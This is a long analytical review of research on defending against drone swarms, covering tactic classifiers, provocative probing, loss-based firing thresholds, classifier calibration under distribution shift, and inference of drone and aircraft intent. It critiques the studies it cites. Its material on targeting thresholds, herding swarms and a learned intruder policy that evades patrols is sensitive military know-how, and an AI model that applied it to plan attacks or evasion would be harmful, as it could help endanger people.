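The program can choose good paths only because it can simulate how attackers using each of the four tactics would respond to them. If the real swarm follows a fifth tactic, the score doesn't apply to that swarm, and the defenders will have flown paths designed to increase the network's confidence in its answers. Varied training doesn't fix this, because the researchers varied the defenders and the noise but kept the same four tactics.

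In all four of those tactics the attackers pursue the defenders, but real attackers may evade them instead. Ukrinform's *Shahed drones begin maneuvering when interceptor drones approach* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said Russia's Shahed-type attack drones had begun to manoeuvre when Ukrainian interceptors approached. He said this on April 30, 2026, according to NV's *Moscow upgrades its attack drones with evasive maneuver capabilities*, and suggested that the drones probably rely on a camera. Engineers could add evasion as a fifth tactic. But the report shows that an opponent can change his drones' behaviour during a war, and until engineers updated the simulation, the program would choose paths for the old behaviour.

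The Naval Postgraduate School group uses different assumptions in different papers. In the February 2026 study by Walton and colleagues, the attackers fly towards the protected asset, steer away from nearby defenders and keep a certain distance from one another. A program plans the armed defenders' paths to maximise the asset's chance of survival. In one case, 25 defenders, whose weapons reached 50% further and fired twice as fast, faced 100 attackers. When the defenders stayed in place, some attackers got through and destroyed the asset. Following optimised paths, the defenders both shot attackers and herded them away, which improved the asset's chances.

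The study's main contribution is how it handles drone losses. Drones are destroyed at random, and each loss changes how the survivors move, which makes the exact problem very hard to optimise. Walton and colleagues compared three simplifications. The simplest lets destroyed defenders keep herding the swarm ("ghost herding"). Another scales each drone's influence by its chance of having survived, and a third removes a drone once that chance falls to 50%. They tested all three against 200 random simulations of a battle between 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders. The two that account for losses came close to the simulation results, but the simplest did not.

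They then calculated how many defenders it would take to protect the asset almost certainly against 50 attackers:

| Treatment of losses | Attackers' weapons reach 10% further | Defenders' weapons reach 10% further |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed drones keep their influence | 21 | 21 |
| Influence falls with the chance of survival | about 52 | 37 |
| Influence ends at a 50% chance of survival | about 65 | 30 |

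The simplest version gives 21 defenders in both columns. This is a good reason to distrust it, because longer-ranged weapons should help the side that has them. The other two versions differ by up to 13 defenders, so none of these numbers is a reliable guide to the size of a real force. Walton and colleagues add that nobody has yet calibrated the model against a physical system.

The defence depends on knowing the tactic. Walton and colleagues assume that the defender knows, or can estimate, both how the swarm coordinates and what its weapons can do. They saw similar behaviour when they tried a different rule for how the attackers keep together, so that detail may not matter much. The attackers' reaction to defenders surely matters more. Defenders cannot herd a swarm that ignores them, and a swarm that hunts them would fly towards the drones meant to drive it off. Walton and colleagues do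 not test their plans against a swarm that behaves differently from the one they were designed for, so it is unclear how much a wrong label would weaken the defence.

The table suggests that correctly identifying a swarm's tactic would not be enough to plan the defense. Shifting a 10% advantage in weapon range from one side to the other changes the number of defenders required by 15 or 35, depending on how losses are treated. A swarm's movements before anyone fires give a classifier little information about the range of its weapons. Walton and colleagues propose combining a classifier that identifies the tactic during the engagement with a planner that adapts to the result and to losses on both sides. This is sensible, but the planner would still need information about the weapons from another source.

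### When a probe provokes

A manoeuvre intended to reveal the swarm's tactic is also a signal to the opponent. This hardly matters in open war, because a swarm that is already attacking can't become much more hostile. In a crisis, the defender may not know whether the approaching drones will attack at all, and the swarm's controller also has to interpret what the defender's drones are doing.

On February 3, 2026, an American F-35 shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 drone that was approaching the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. The US military said that the drone had approached "aggressively" but "with unclear intent", according to The Straits Times' *US shoots down Iranian drone approaching aircraft carrier, official says*. The carrier was about 500 miles from Iran, and a military spokesman quoted in TWZ's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone (Updated)*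 said that the drone "unnecessarily maneuvered toward the ship". Iran's Tasnim news agency said only that contact with a drone over international waters had ended for unknown reasons. These accounts don't establish whether the drone was attacking, watching or testing the carrier's reaction, and the Americans shot it down without claiming to know. A commander who sends drones towards an unidentified swarm is relying on its controller to hold fire under similar uncertainty.

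Provoking a swarm can also make its reaction less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of hostile swarms and 10% of harmless ones would turn towards the defenders without a probe. A turn is then nine times as likely from a hostile swarm as from a harmless one. If the defenders' approaching drones alarm the controllers of harmless swarms, and 60% of those swarms turn as well, a turn is only 1.5 times as likely from a hostile swarm. The four-tactic networks could not represent this uncertainty anyway, because each of their classes is a way of attacking.

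Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states, and some of their findings favour probing. *Provocation & Resolve in International Politics* (Nurullayev, 2022) examines "provocative probes", in which one state provokes another to learn how committed it is to a disputed issue. It finds statistical evidence that such probes can produce reliable information about the target's resolve. *How States Provoke Adversaries to Solicit Information* (Nurullayev, Kerr and Knudson, 2023) presents a bargaining model in which the strategy makes theoretical sense.

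In *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024) assume that a challenger's signals strengthen the target's resolve, but in their model provocation does not always make conflict more likely. A signal that risks angering the target is more credible because the challenger takes that risk by sending it. What the target learns from the signal can outweigh the anger and lead to a more generous offer.

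This research gives only limited support for probing a swarm. It concerns governments' resolve in a dispute rather than drones' targeting rules, and a government usually has time to think. The benefit Cho and colleagues describe also depends on the target learning something about the challenger from the signal. Defenders flying an optimised path aren't trying to communicate anything to the other side, so their movements may provoke it without reassuring it.

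The 2025 study suggests a partial reply, which is to keep the probes outside weapon range. When the researchers looked for the smallest useful number of defenders, they confined the defenders to an area the attackers' weapons could not reach, allowing for how far the attackers could fly forward in the time. This is easy under the original settings, because a weapon reaches only one unit and the swarms are still nearly 40 units apart after 20 steps, even if the fastest defenders fly straight at the attackers.

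Flying the defenders straight at the attackers was the least informative motion, and it probably looks the most threatening. A planner could therefore forbid any approach without losing much information, and have the drones spread out or fly sideways over friendly territory instead. This would take only one more constraint, since the program can already limit where the defenders go.

Distance is more likely to protect the probes than to prevent alarm. An opponent may still take ten drones fanning out as the start of an encirclement. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that escalation will depend on effects on the ground, not on whether a system uses AI, which suggests that unarmed drones staying well back are a fairly safe choice. But it also warns that the speed and opacity of AI systems leave more room for misperception. An optimised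 path, for example, may have no purpose that an observer, or even the defending officer, can recognise.

Keeping the probes far away may also make them useless. The simulated attackers respond to defenders at any distance, as though they could always detect every one. If real attack drones depend on a camera, as Beskrestnov suspects of the Shaheds, they may not detect a probe until it comes close. The defender would then have to choose between keeping the probes at a safe distance, where the swarm may not react, and moving them closer, which the swarm's controller could interpret as an attack.

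## When an uncertain estimate should change the manoeuvre

Whether a defender should act on an estimate of a swarm's tactic depends on how likely the estimate is to be right and how much harm each possible mistake would do. A fixed rule, such as acting whenever the classifier is 80% confident, will therefore suit some decisions and not others.

### A worked case

Suppose a defender can choose between three manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A works well against a coordinated swarm, meaning one that shares out its targets. Manoeuvre B works well against an uncoordinated swarm, and the hedge is a compromise. The table gives the number of defending craft he can expect to lose (all the figures are invented):

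| Manoeuvre | Coordinated swarm | Uncoordinated swarm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| Hedge | 4 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the swarm is coordinated, the expected losses are:

A: 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p

B: 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p

Hedge: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

A beats the hedge when p is above 1/2 (5 − 3p < 3 + p), and B beats it when p is below 1/3 (1 + 7p < 3 + p). The defender should hedge when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, although the hedge is never the best choice against a swarm whose type he knows. New information helps him only if it moves p across one of these boundaries, so revising p from 45% to 35% doesn't help.

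With even odds and no classifier, the best he can do is lose 3.5 craft on average, using either A or the hedge. Now give him a classifier that is equally accurate on both kinds of swarm, and suppose he always obeys it. He loses 1.5 craft on average when it is right (2 or 1) and 6.5 when it is wrong (8 or 5). The table compares him with a defender who knows the classifier's true accuracy and picks the best manoeuvre accordingly:

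| Classifier's accuracy | Losses if he always obeys | Losses if he knows the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

At 60%, A is the best choice when the output is "coordinated", with an expected loss of 3.2. When the output is "uncoordinated", there is still a 40% chance of coordination, so the informed defender hedges, with an expected loss of 3.4. The obedient defender chooses B instead, with an expected loss of 3.8. The informed defender's expected loss averages 3.3 across the two outputs.

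A classifier that overstates its confidence can therefore be useless or even harmful. If the 60% classifier displays 97% confidence and the defender believes it, he does no better than he would with no classifier. If its output is pure chance and he believes it, he loses half a craft more per engagement. A defender who knows the true accuracy does no worse on average with the classifier than without it, because he can ignore its output. The accuracies that Peltier and colleagues measured in simulation, even with heavy noise, are well above the 60% at which following the classifier stops helping in this example. But accuracy could fall in real conditions while the displayed confidence stays high.

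Whether to act on a classifier's output depends on how common coordinated swarms are, as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose only 10% of swarms are coordinated. Always choosing B then loses an average of 1.7 craft. A classifier that is right 80% of the time will output "coordinated" for 26 swarms in 100, but only 8 of those (31%) really are. This is below the 1/3 threshold, so B remains the best choice whatever the classifier outputs. Following the classifier would raise the average loss to 1.94 craft.

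### The decision to fire

A wrong manoeuvre costs some craft, while a wrong shot can kill people who posed no threat. The calculation has the same form. Let *p* now be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, L_false the loss from shooting at a harmless one, and L_miss the loss from failing to shoot at an attacker. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false and holding fire has one of p × L_miss. Firing is better when

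p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

The threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal, 90% if a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, and 10% if a missed attacker is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot. Two officers can therefore agree about what the radar shows and still disagree about whether to fire. The formula leaves out warnings, jamming and waiting for a better look. These work like the hedge, and one of them will often be the best choice when the probability is intermediate.

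Hostile aircraft are usually rare, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to this probability. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 radar tracks are hostile and that a classifier correctly labels 93% of hostile tracks and 93% of harmless ones. It flags about 9 of the hostile tracks, but also about 69 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 12% of the flagged tracks are hostile. Firing on a flag alone would make sense only if missing an attacker were at least seven and a half times as bad as shooting at a harmless aircraft.

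The flag is still useful, because a crew can point a camera at 79 tracks much sooner than at 1,000. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, a track flagged by both would have a 64% chance of being hostile. But two programs that use the same radar track will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. In open battle, with half the tracks hostile, a track with a single flag would have a 93% chance of being hostile.

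### Whether the stated probabilities hold up

These thresholds work only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 90%, for example, nine in ten should be correct. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting the answers into bands of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. A classifier with a small gap can still be unhelpful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be calibrated while giving the base rate for every input, which doesn't help the user distinguish one case from another.

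Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If engineers calibrated the test above on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, it would correctly give each flagged track a 93% chance of being hostile, but that figure would be badly wrong for the 1,000 tracks. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. For the scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 used earlier, a constant of 2 lowers the top probability from 61% to 43% without changing the order of the classes. Engineers choose the constant using examples from familiar conditions, so it may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

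The recent evidence on distribution shift comes from photographs, medical scans and engineering data, so it applies to swarms only by analogy. Most of it is discouraging. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other degradation. Every network got worse as the degradation increased. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, counteracted this. A third technique roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

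*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe shifts in the data, corrections made after training can leave a model worse calibrated than no correction. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of object detection in street scenes, found that such corrections lost most of their benefit when the sensor data were corrupted. Methods that also accounted for how unusual each input was did consistently better.

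Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, give more reason for hope. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different scanner or population. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated, and ensembles helped. Adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration data also helped single models. Better calibration in new conditions often meant worse calibration in familiar ones, so a defender would have to judge how often he expects to meet new conditions.

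The two studies may disagree about ensembles because they used different kinds. Lehmann and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only what they added on top, so the members of an ensemble probably had the same blind spots. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models. Ten networks trained on one simulation of a swarm would share all of that simulation's assumptions, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

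More tuning in the simulator may not help. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods for producing a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In familiar conditions, the best family of methods came very close to 95% on all seven datasets. Under the most severe shifts, such as ship speeds above any in the training data, ranges from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The benefit of tuning on familiar data was almost unrelated to its benefit under these shifts (a correlation of 0.04).

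Lawal and colleagues also found that when they calibrated on readings from engines the model had already trained on, the ranges were too narrow, and coverage of new engines fell by two to six percentage points even without any shift. This mistake would be easy to repeat with swarms, because successive observation windows from one engagement also resemble one another. Researchers should therefore use each engagement for either training or calibration, but not both.

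### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is too low. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Chow's work of 1970 with the best rule for abstaining when the loss from doing so is known. In its simplest form, the rule is that the system should abstain when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the loss from abstaining. If abstaining loses a fifth as much as an error, the system should abstain below 80% confidence. The hedge in the worked case works in much the same way, since the defender uses it when neither answer is probable enough to act on.

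Ideally, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would refuse exactly the 20% of cases it would get wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study why real classifiers fall short. One reason is that they rank cases badly, giving some wrong answers higher confidence than some correct ones. Most calibration methods rescale the confidence scores without reordering them, so a system set to answer a fixed share of cases will still refuse the same ones. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly, but it barely helped in their tests. Ensembles of five networks helped most.

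Calibration matters for abstention because a defender doesn't refuse a fixed share of cases. He compares each probability with a threshold derived from his losses, and a true 60% that the system displays as 85% will pass a threshold of 80%.

Rabanser and Papernot also found that as conditions moved further from the training data, abstention became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones, and classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, for example, average accuracy fell to 15% under the heaviest simulated cloud, but the networks were still confident enough to answer almost every time.

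The opposite failure is to refuse nearly everything. In the engineering study, the one method able to abstain did so on 85% of cases under severe shift. Its remaining answers were mostly reliable, but when predicting the strength of concrete older than any it had trained on, it answered only 3% of the time, and its predicted range contained the true value in only 67% of those cases. Suppose a swarm classifier refused 85% of the time and was right in 97% of the cases it answered, and the defender hedged whenever it refused. In the worked case, he would lose about 3.2 craft instead of 3.5, so the system would be safe to use but would help only a little.

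### Noticing an unfamiliar swarm

Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a network's confidence shows how strongly it favours one of its known classes over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors based on the models' output scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

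Training a network on four swarm tactics likewise does not require it to learn what separates them from a fifth. High accuracy on the four is little reassurance that it would detect a fifth as unfamiliar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same design but different training, and found that accuracy did not reliably predict how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs.

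Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. If engineers added evasive drones to the extra class, a classifier might likewise catch other evasive drones but miss whatever is invented next.

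A check outside the classifier might do better. Once the network had named a tactic, a program could simulate where attackers using that tactic should be two seconds later and compare the result with the radar data. This might expose a swarm that flew unlike all four tactics, but it would not expose a swarm that imitated one of them. The check would also use up some of the time the defender needs to respond.

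### Who sets the losses

All these calculations combine probabilities, which a classifier can estimate from data, with losses, which depend on what the defender values. More radar data won't determine how many decoys a ship is worth or how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) base their account of military AI in *Artificial Intelligence in War* on this distinction. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement as specifying the payoffs, which in a military setting means setting objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement. They argue that as machines make prediction cheaper, judgement becomes more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. A machine can carry out people's judgement repeatedly if they can state in advance exactly which action to take under which conditions;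 otherwise, somebody has to judge each case.

Goldfarb and Lindsay consider automation risky when the goals are clear but the data are poor, and give targeting errors as their example. Swarm defence largely fits this description, because keeping the ship afloat is a clear enough goal but there are few reliable records of real swarm attacks. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay add that war may lack clear judgement as well as good data.

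Judgement also takes time. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, model a person who can take a safe action with a known payoff S, or a risky one that will pay either more (R) or less (r). He already has a perfect prediction of the situation, but has to think to find out which payoff the risky action would bring. If he thinks first, and then takes the risky action only if it turns out to be the better one, his expected payoff is

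λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ) × (vR + (1 − v)S)

Here λ is the chance that he works out the answer in a given period, δ is the share of the payoff that survives a period's delay, and v is the chance that the risky action is the better one. Suppose S = 1, R = 2, v = 1/2 and he has a 25% chance of working out the answer each second. If a second's delay reduces the payoff by 1%, thinking is worth about 1.46 and he should think. If it halves the payoff, thinking is worth only 0.6 and he should take the safe action at once.

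An officer facing a swarm may have no safe action, because holding fire is also risky. Planners then have to decide before the attack what loss to assign to each manoeuvre against each tactic. This takes more work, because they must consider many situations that will never arise. Three manoeuvres against four tactics require 12 figures, but ten attributes would produce 1,024 tactics, which would require 3,072.

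When there are only seconds to decide, the officer on watch mostly applies losses that other people have set, perhaps the commanders who wrote the rules of engagement or an engineer who chose a threshold. If nobody chose a threshold deliberately, the system still has one. A program that acts on the more probable class has a threshold of 50%, which treats shooting down an airliner and missing an attacker as equally bad. Such a threshold can easily be mistaken for a technical setting, although it is among the most important judgements in the system.

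*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) challenges the distinction between machine prediction and human judgement. The OODA loop is a military model of decision-making with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The article argues that people make sense of information through experience, culture and context, and that the line between prediction and judgement will become increasingly blurred. The swarm classifiers support this, because whoever draws up the list of classes makes a judgement that later looks like part of the prediction. A defender who relied on a list containing only ways of attacking would already have accepted that the drones were hostile.

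The distinction is still useful because it helps identify which numbers in the system more data could correct. More data could correct a wrong probability of coordination but could not show that a threshold of 50% was wrong, and whoever chose that threshold has to answer for it.

The officer may also know things the planners did not. A ceasefire signed an hour ago makes a wrongful shot far worse, and a late airliner changes the base rate. He can't rework the losses in four seconds, but he could do so before any drones appear, for instance by switching between thresholds that commanders have approved for peace, crisis and war. That would leave him some judgement from hour to hour, provided the system shows him which threshold is in force and the assumptions behind it about the two kinds of mistake.

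## Inferring the intent of drones and combat aircraft

A commander who has set a threshold for firing still needs to know how likely an approaching aircraft is to be hostile, and the swarm-tactic networks can't estimate that. Several research groups have built systems for single drones and combat aircraft that come closer to doing so. But the groups use "intent" to mean quite different things, including a threat label, a destination and the enemy's next position, so a system with 93% accuracy may reveal less about an opponent's purpose than one with 72%.

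### Aircraft type and combat geometry

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system for combat pilots that labels another aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The system first estimates the aircraft's type, then combines that estimate with how the aircraft is flying relative to the pilot's own.

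The eight types include fighters, bombers, airliners, air-to-air missiles and small drones. Every second, three classifiers estimate an aircraft's type from its altitude, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Bombers and airliners are hard to tell apart in these data, and so are military and civilian helicopters.

Bhutia and colleagues therefore use Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows a system to assign belief to a group of possibilities, such as "bomber or airliner", without dividing it between them. Suppose a classifier that is right 81% of the time gives a bomber 50%, an airliner 40% and everything else 10%. The system multiplies these figures by 0.81 and assigns the missing 19% to "any of the eight types". This leaves 40.5% for a bomber and 32.4% for an airliner. It then compares the gap between them with their total:

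(40.5 − 32.4) / (40.5 + 32.4) = 0.11

The labels "bomber" and "airliner" each keep about 11% of the belief assigned to them, leaving 4.5% and 3.6%. The 64.8% removed from them goes to "bomber or airliner". If the classifier had assigned no belief to "airliner", the ratio would have been 1 and "bomber" would have kept all the belief assigned to it.

The system then merges the three classifiers' beliefs with those from earlier seconds. It identified the type correctly 88% of the time, compared with 81% for the best single classifier and 85% with the standard rule for merging beliefs. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted an answer of "bomber or airliner" as correct for either, at least when they scored whole flights.

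To decide whether an aircraft is attacking, Bhutia and colleagues wrote three rules based on fighter pilots' doctrine:

1. The distance to the pilot's aircraft is shrinking.
2. The other aircraft's nose points towards the pilot's aircraft, within a limit that depends on where it is.
3. If it is behind the pilot, its heading is within 90 degrees of his.

A decision tree, a series of simple tests learned from examples, then estimates the intent. Its input is six numbers: the belief in each of three threat levels, and the share of the last second for which each rule held. It was right 93% of the time in simulated one-against-one encounters.

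Because an opponent can change his mind, the system compares each new estimate of intent with the one it has built up from earlier evidence, and starts over if the two differ too much. Without this restart, old evidence outweighed new evidence and accuracy fell to 85%. But the decision tree alone, which doesn't combine evidence over time, also reached 93%. The researchers argue that their method adds confidence to the correct answers, but that is an improvement only if the tree was underconfident.

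### How far the rules determine the answer

The intent labels come from a lookup table that crosses the threat level with whether the aircraft is attacking:

| Type of aircraft | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter or missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Small drone or military helicopter | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

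(The definitions list an attacking drone or military helicopter under both hostile and suspicious, so that entry is ambiguous.)

Bhutia and colleagues used the same three rules to label stretches of flight as attacking and to produce half of the decision tree's input. None of the labels is a record of what anyone intended. Anyone who knew the aircraft's true type could reproduce most of them with a few lines of code, without machine learning. The tree's errors therefore probably come largely from uncertainty about the type, and the 93% measures how well the system recovers the rules when it has to guess the type. A pilot might find that useful, since he can't apply the rules without knowing the type either.

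In one of the researchers' examples, the system labels an approaching missile hostile, then changes the label to suspicious once the missile veers away. The new label is correct under the rules, but whoever fired the missile presumably has the same intent as before. The rules would also label a friendly fighter hostile if it joined formation from behind and to one side, and would label a bomber only suspicious if it passed by on its way to a city.

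The type estimates are also flawed, because the simulation limits airliners and bombers to between 75 and 105 metres a second, less than half the cruising speed of real airliners. An aircraft flying at 240 metres a second and 35,000 feet fits only the ranges for fighters and missiles. The system might therefore put a real airliner in the most dangerous group and label it hostile if it flew towards the pilot. The aircraft's radar cross-section could prevent this error by showing that it was an airliner.

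Bhutia and colleagues also tested the system with random errors added to its scaled inputs. Accuracy fell to 87% when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, and to 81% at 0.5. They acknowledge that the method assumes a single target and doesn't model cooperation or deception.

### Recognising a mission flown in an unfamiliar way

*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) labels each simulated drone with the objective of the computer program that flew it. The objective is one of five "mission intents": transit, reconnaissance, probe (testing a boundary without committing to an attack), strike and escape. These labels are somewhat closer to a purpose, because two to six programs pursue each objective in different ways.

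That variety also allows a harder test, in which the researchers kept one whole program per intent out of training. A system then had to recognise, for example, a kind of reconnaissance flight it had never seen. They repeated the test with three different selections of programs. Their best system, a small vision-language model (which takes both text and images as input), had an average accuracy of 71.6% when given the radar track, some calculated descriptions of the movement (such as how direct the path was) and one camera image. The best system using only the radar track reached 67.9%. This difference is smaller than the typical variation between selections, about five points, so it is weak evidence that the extra information raises accuracy.

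The best system recognised 94% of both strikes and transits but only 24% of probes, and the best radar-only system recognised just 3% of probes. The training data contained only one probe program, which may explain much of the poor results on probes. A probe may also look like a strike until the drone turns back. Telling the two apart matters to a defender, and the Americans faced a similar question when an Iranian drone approached their aircraft carrier in February 2026.

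Answers were also much worse when the systems had only the early part of the radar track. Chen and colleagues used a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the five intents. The best system scored 70% with the whole track, 59% with the first half and 44% with the first quarter, where the best radar-only system did slightly better, at 47%. When a 40% stretch of the track was missing, the best system scored about 60%.

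The simulation makes the task easier than it would be in reality by picking out which radar returns belong to the drone and giving the system the location of the area the drone might attack. It makes the task harder in one respect, since every program flew with every payload, including a bomb and an ordinary box, and the payload therefore contains no information about the mission. A real defender who saw a bomb would surely take it into account.

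### Inferring what a drone is trying to gain

Perrusquía and colleagues (2024) tried to infer both a drone's intention class and the reward it appears to pursue. In machine learning, a reward is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for whoever is acting. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

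Suppose the possible rewards all have this form:

reward = a × closeness to the power station − b × energy used

If a drone makes a long detour past the power station, *a* must be fairly large compared with *b*. The reward is more informative than a label such as "surveillance", because it can also help predict what the drone will do if someone blocks its route.

However, the same flight is always compatible with more than one reward. Doubling both *a* and *b* does not change which route is best, and if both are zero, every route is equally good. The software therefore needs further assumptions to choose between rewards. Its result also depends on the list of things that the drone might care about. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) warns that errors in designing this list can lead to misunderstanding the agent's intentions. If the list includes the power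 station but not the football match next to it, a drone filming the match will appear to value the power station.

Perrusquía and colleagues' "control-physics informed" method combines knowledge of how aircraft fly with patterns learned from data. The laws of flight should rule out some explanations of a track, leaving less for the network to learn from examples. A research summary in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2021* says the work is motivated by two problems, that drones' intentions are often hidden and that false positives need to be rare.

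*DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) reports a 48.28% performance improvement from the method but does not state the baseline or what was measured. The figure is not an accuracy. Cutting an error from 29 metres to 15 would be a 48.28% improvement, and so would cutting it from 2.9 metres to 1.5. Without the baseline, readers cannot tell how often a defender could rely on the inferred intention.

### A test on real radar data

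Researchers at Cambridge have tested a method for inferring drone intent on real radar tracks, which is rare in this field. The work responded to the disruption at Gatwick Airport in 2018, when possible drone sightings led to cancellations, according to the University of Cambridge's *Real-time drone intent monitoring could enable safer use of drones*. *Detection of malicious intent in non-cooperative drone surveillance* (2021) presented an early version of the method, intended to reveal as soon as possible whether a drone was about to leave its authorised area or enter a prohibited one.

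In the fuller version, Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition*, define intent as the place a drone is heading for, whether a waypoint or its final destination. In each dimension, their basic model of its movement is

acceleration = η · (r − x) − ρ · v + random disturbance

Here x is the drone's position, v its velocity and r its hidden destination. The term with η pulls the drone towards the destination, and the term with ρ is drag. The equation resembles the one used to move the simulated swarm attackers, except that the pull grows with distance and the destination is unknown. Liang and colleagues infer the destination from the drone's observed movement.

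One program keeps many hypotheses about when a drone last changed its destination. It predicts the next radar reading under each hypothesis and gives more weight to those that predict well. It then calculates the probability that each location on the map is the drone's destination. Adding up the probabilities inside a protected zone gives the chance that the drone is heading there.

Unlike a classifier, this approach needs very little training data, because the researchers wrote the model of movement themselves instead of training a network to learn it from labelled examples. It also works for any destination, so an operator can ask about a new zone during the flight without retraining. The approach still depends on the drone having a destination and flying roughly as the equation predicts.

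The real data came from live demonstrations near the port of Antwerp, recorded by a radar designed to detect small drones. In one part of the test, a 3.5-kilogram drone surveyed a site by flying between programmed waypoints. The researchers knew where the waypoints were, so they could check the estimated destinations against the true ones. The software predicted the waypoints well in advance, and in one flight it predicted early that the drone would re-enter its authorised zone. Estimating the destination also slightly reduced the average error in tracking the drone's position, from 13.4 metres to 12.6.

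In another part of the study, the researchers drew an artificial protected zone near the radar and tracked two objects. The software's estimate of the probability that the first was heading for the zone passed 50% up to 20 to 30 seconds before it entered. The software correctly gave the second a low probability. With 25 seconds' warning, a drone flying at 20 metres a second is still 500 metres away. A defender who waits for the probability to reach 90% will have less time.

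This test used a real sensor but no real threat. The zone was artificial, so entering it doesn't show that anyone had a malicious purpose. Two objects are also far too few to estimate how often the software would raise a false alarm at a busy airport, where nearly all aircraft are harmless.

Still, a destination is a good substitute for intent when the decision depends mainly on where the drone will go. An airport has to stop landings if a drone is about to cross the runway, whether its pilot is an attacker or a lost hobbyist. The pilot's purpose matters much more to someone deciding whether to shoot the drone down.

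### Whether inference improves the outcome

Like the swarm-tactic study, these studies measure whether an estimate of intent is correct, but not whether having it leads to better manoeuvres. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) provides a direct comparison, although from the intruder's side.

In the simulation, an intruder drone tries to reach a target in a 10-by-10-kilometre area patrolled by five enemy drones. The intruder flies at 25 metres a second and the enemies at 15. An enemy can detect the intruder from 1.5 kilometres away and attack it from 0.8 kilometres. A learned policy, a program that chooses an action in each situation, steers the intruder. The policy has specialised parts for cruising, avoiding detection and escaping.

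The "intent" in this study is an enemy drone's position and heading at the next time step. A network predicts these from the enemy's recent movements and passes the prediction to the part of the policy that avoids detection. Fu and Yang tested the policy with and without this module, and also tested a simpler policy that handles everything in one part:

| Policy | Reached the target | Average exposures to the enemy |
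|---|---|---|
| One general part | 64% | 1.56 |
| Three specialised parts | 80% | 1.15 |
| Three specialised parts with prediction | 88% | 0.24 |

The results favour prediction, but the evidence that it raises the success rate is weak. Fu and Yang ran each method 50 times, so the rise from 80% to 88% is a difference of four missions, which chance could easily produce. Dividing the policy into specialised parts raised the success rate by twice as much. The fall in exposures is far larger and harder to dismiss. But Fu and Yang describe exposure as a count in one place and a time in seconds in another, and they report success rates of 69% and 77% for two other methods, which are impossible with 50 runs.

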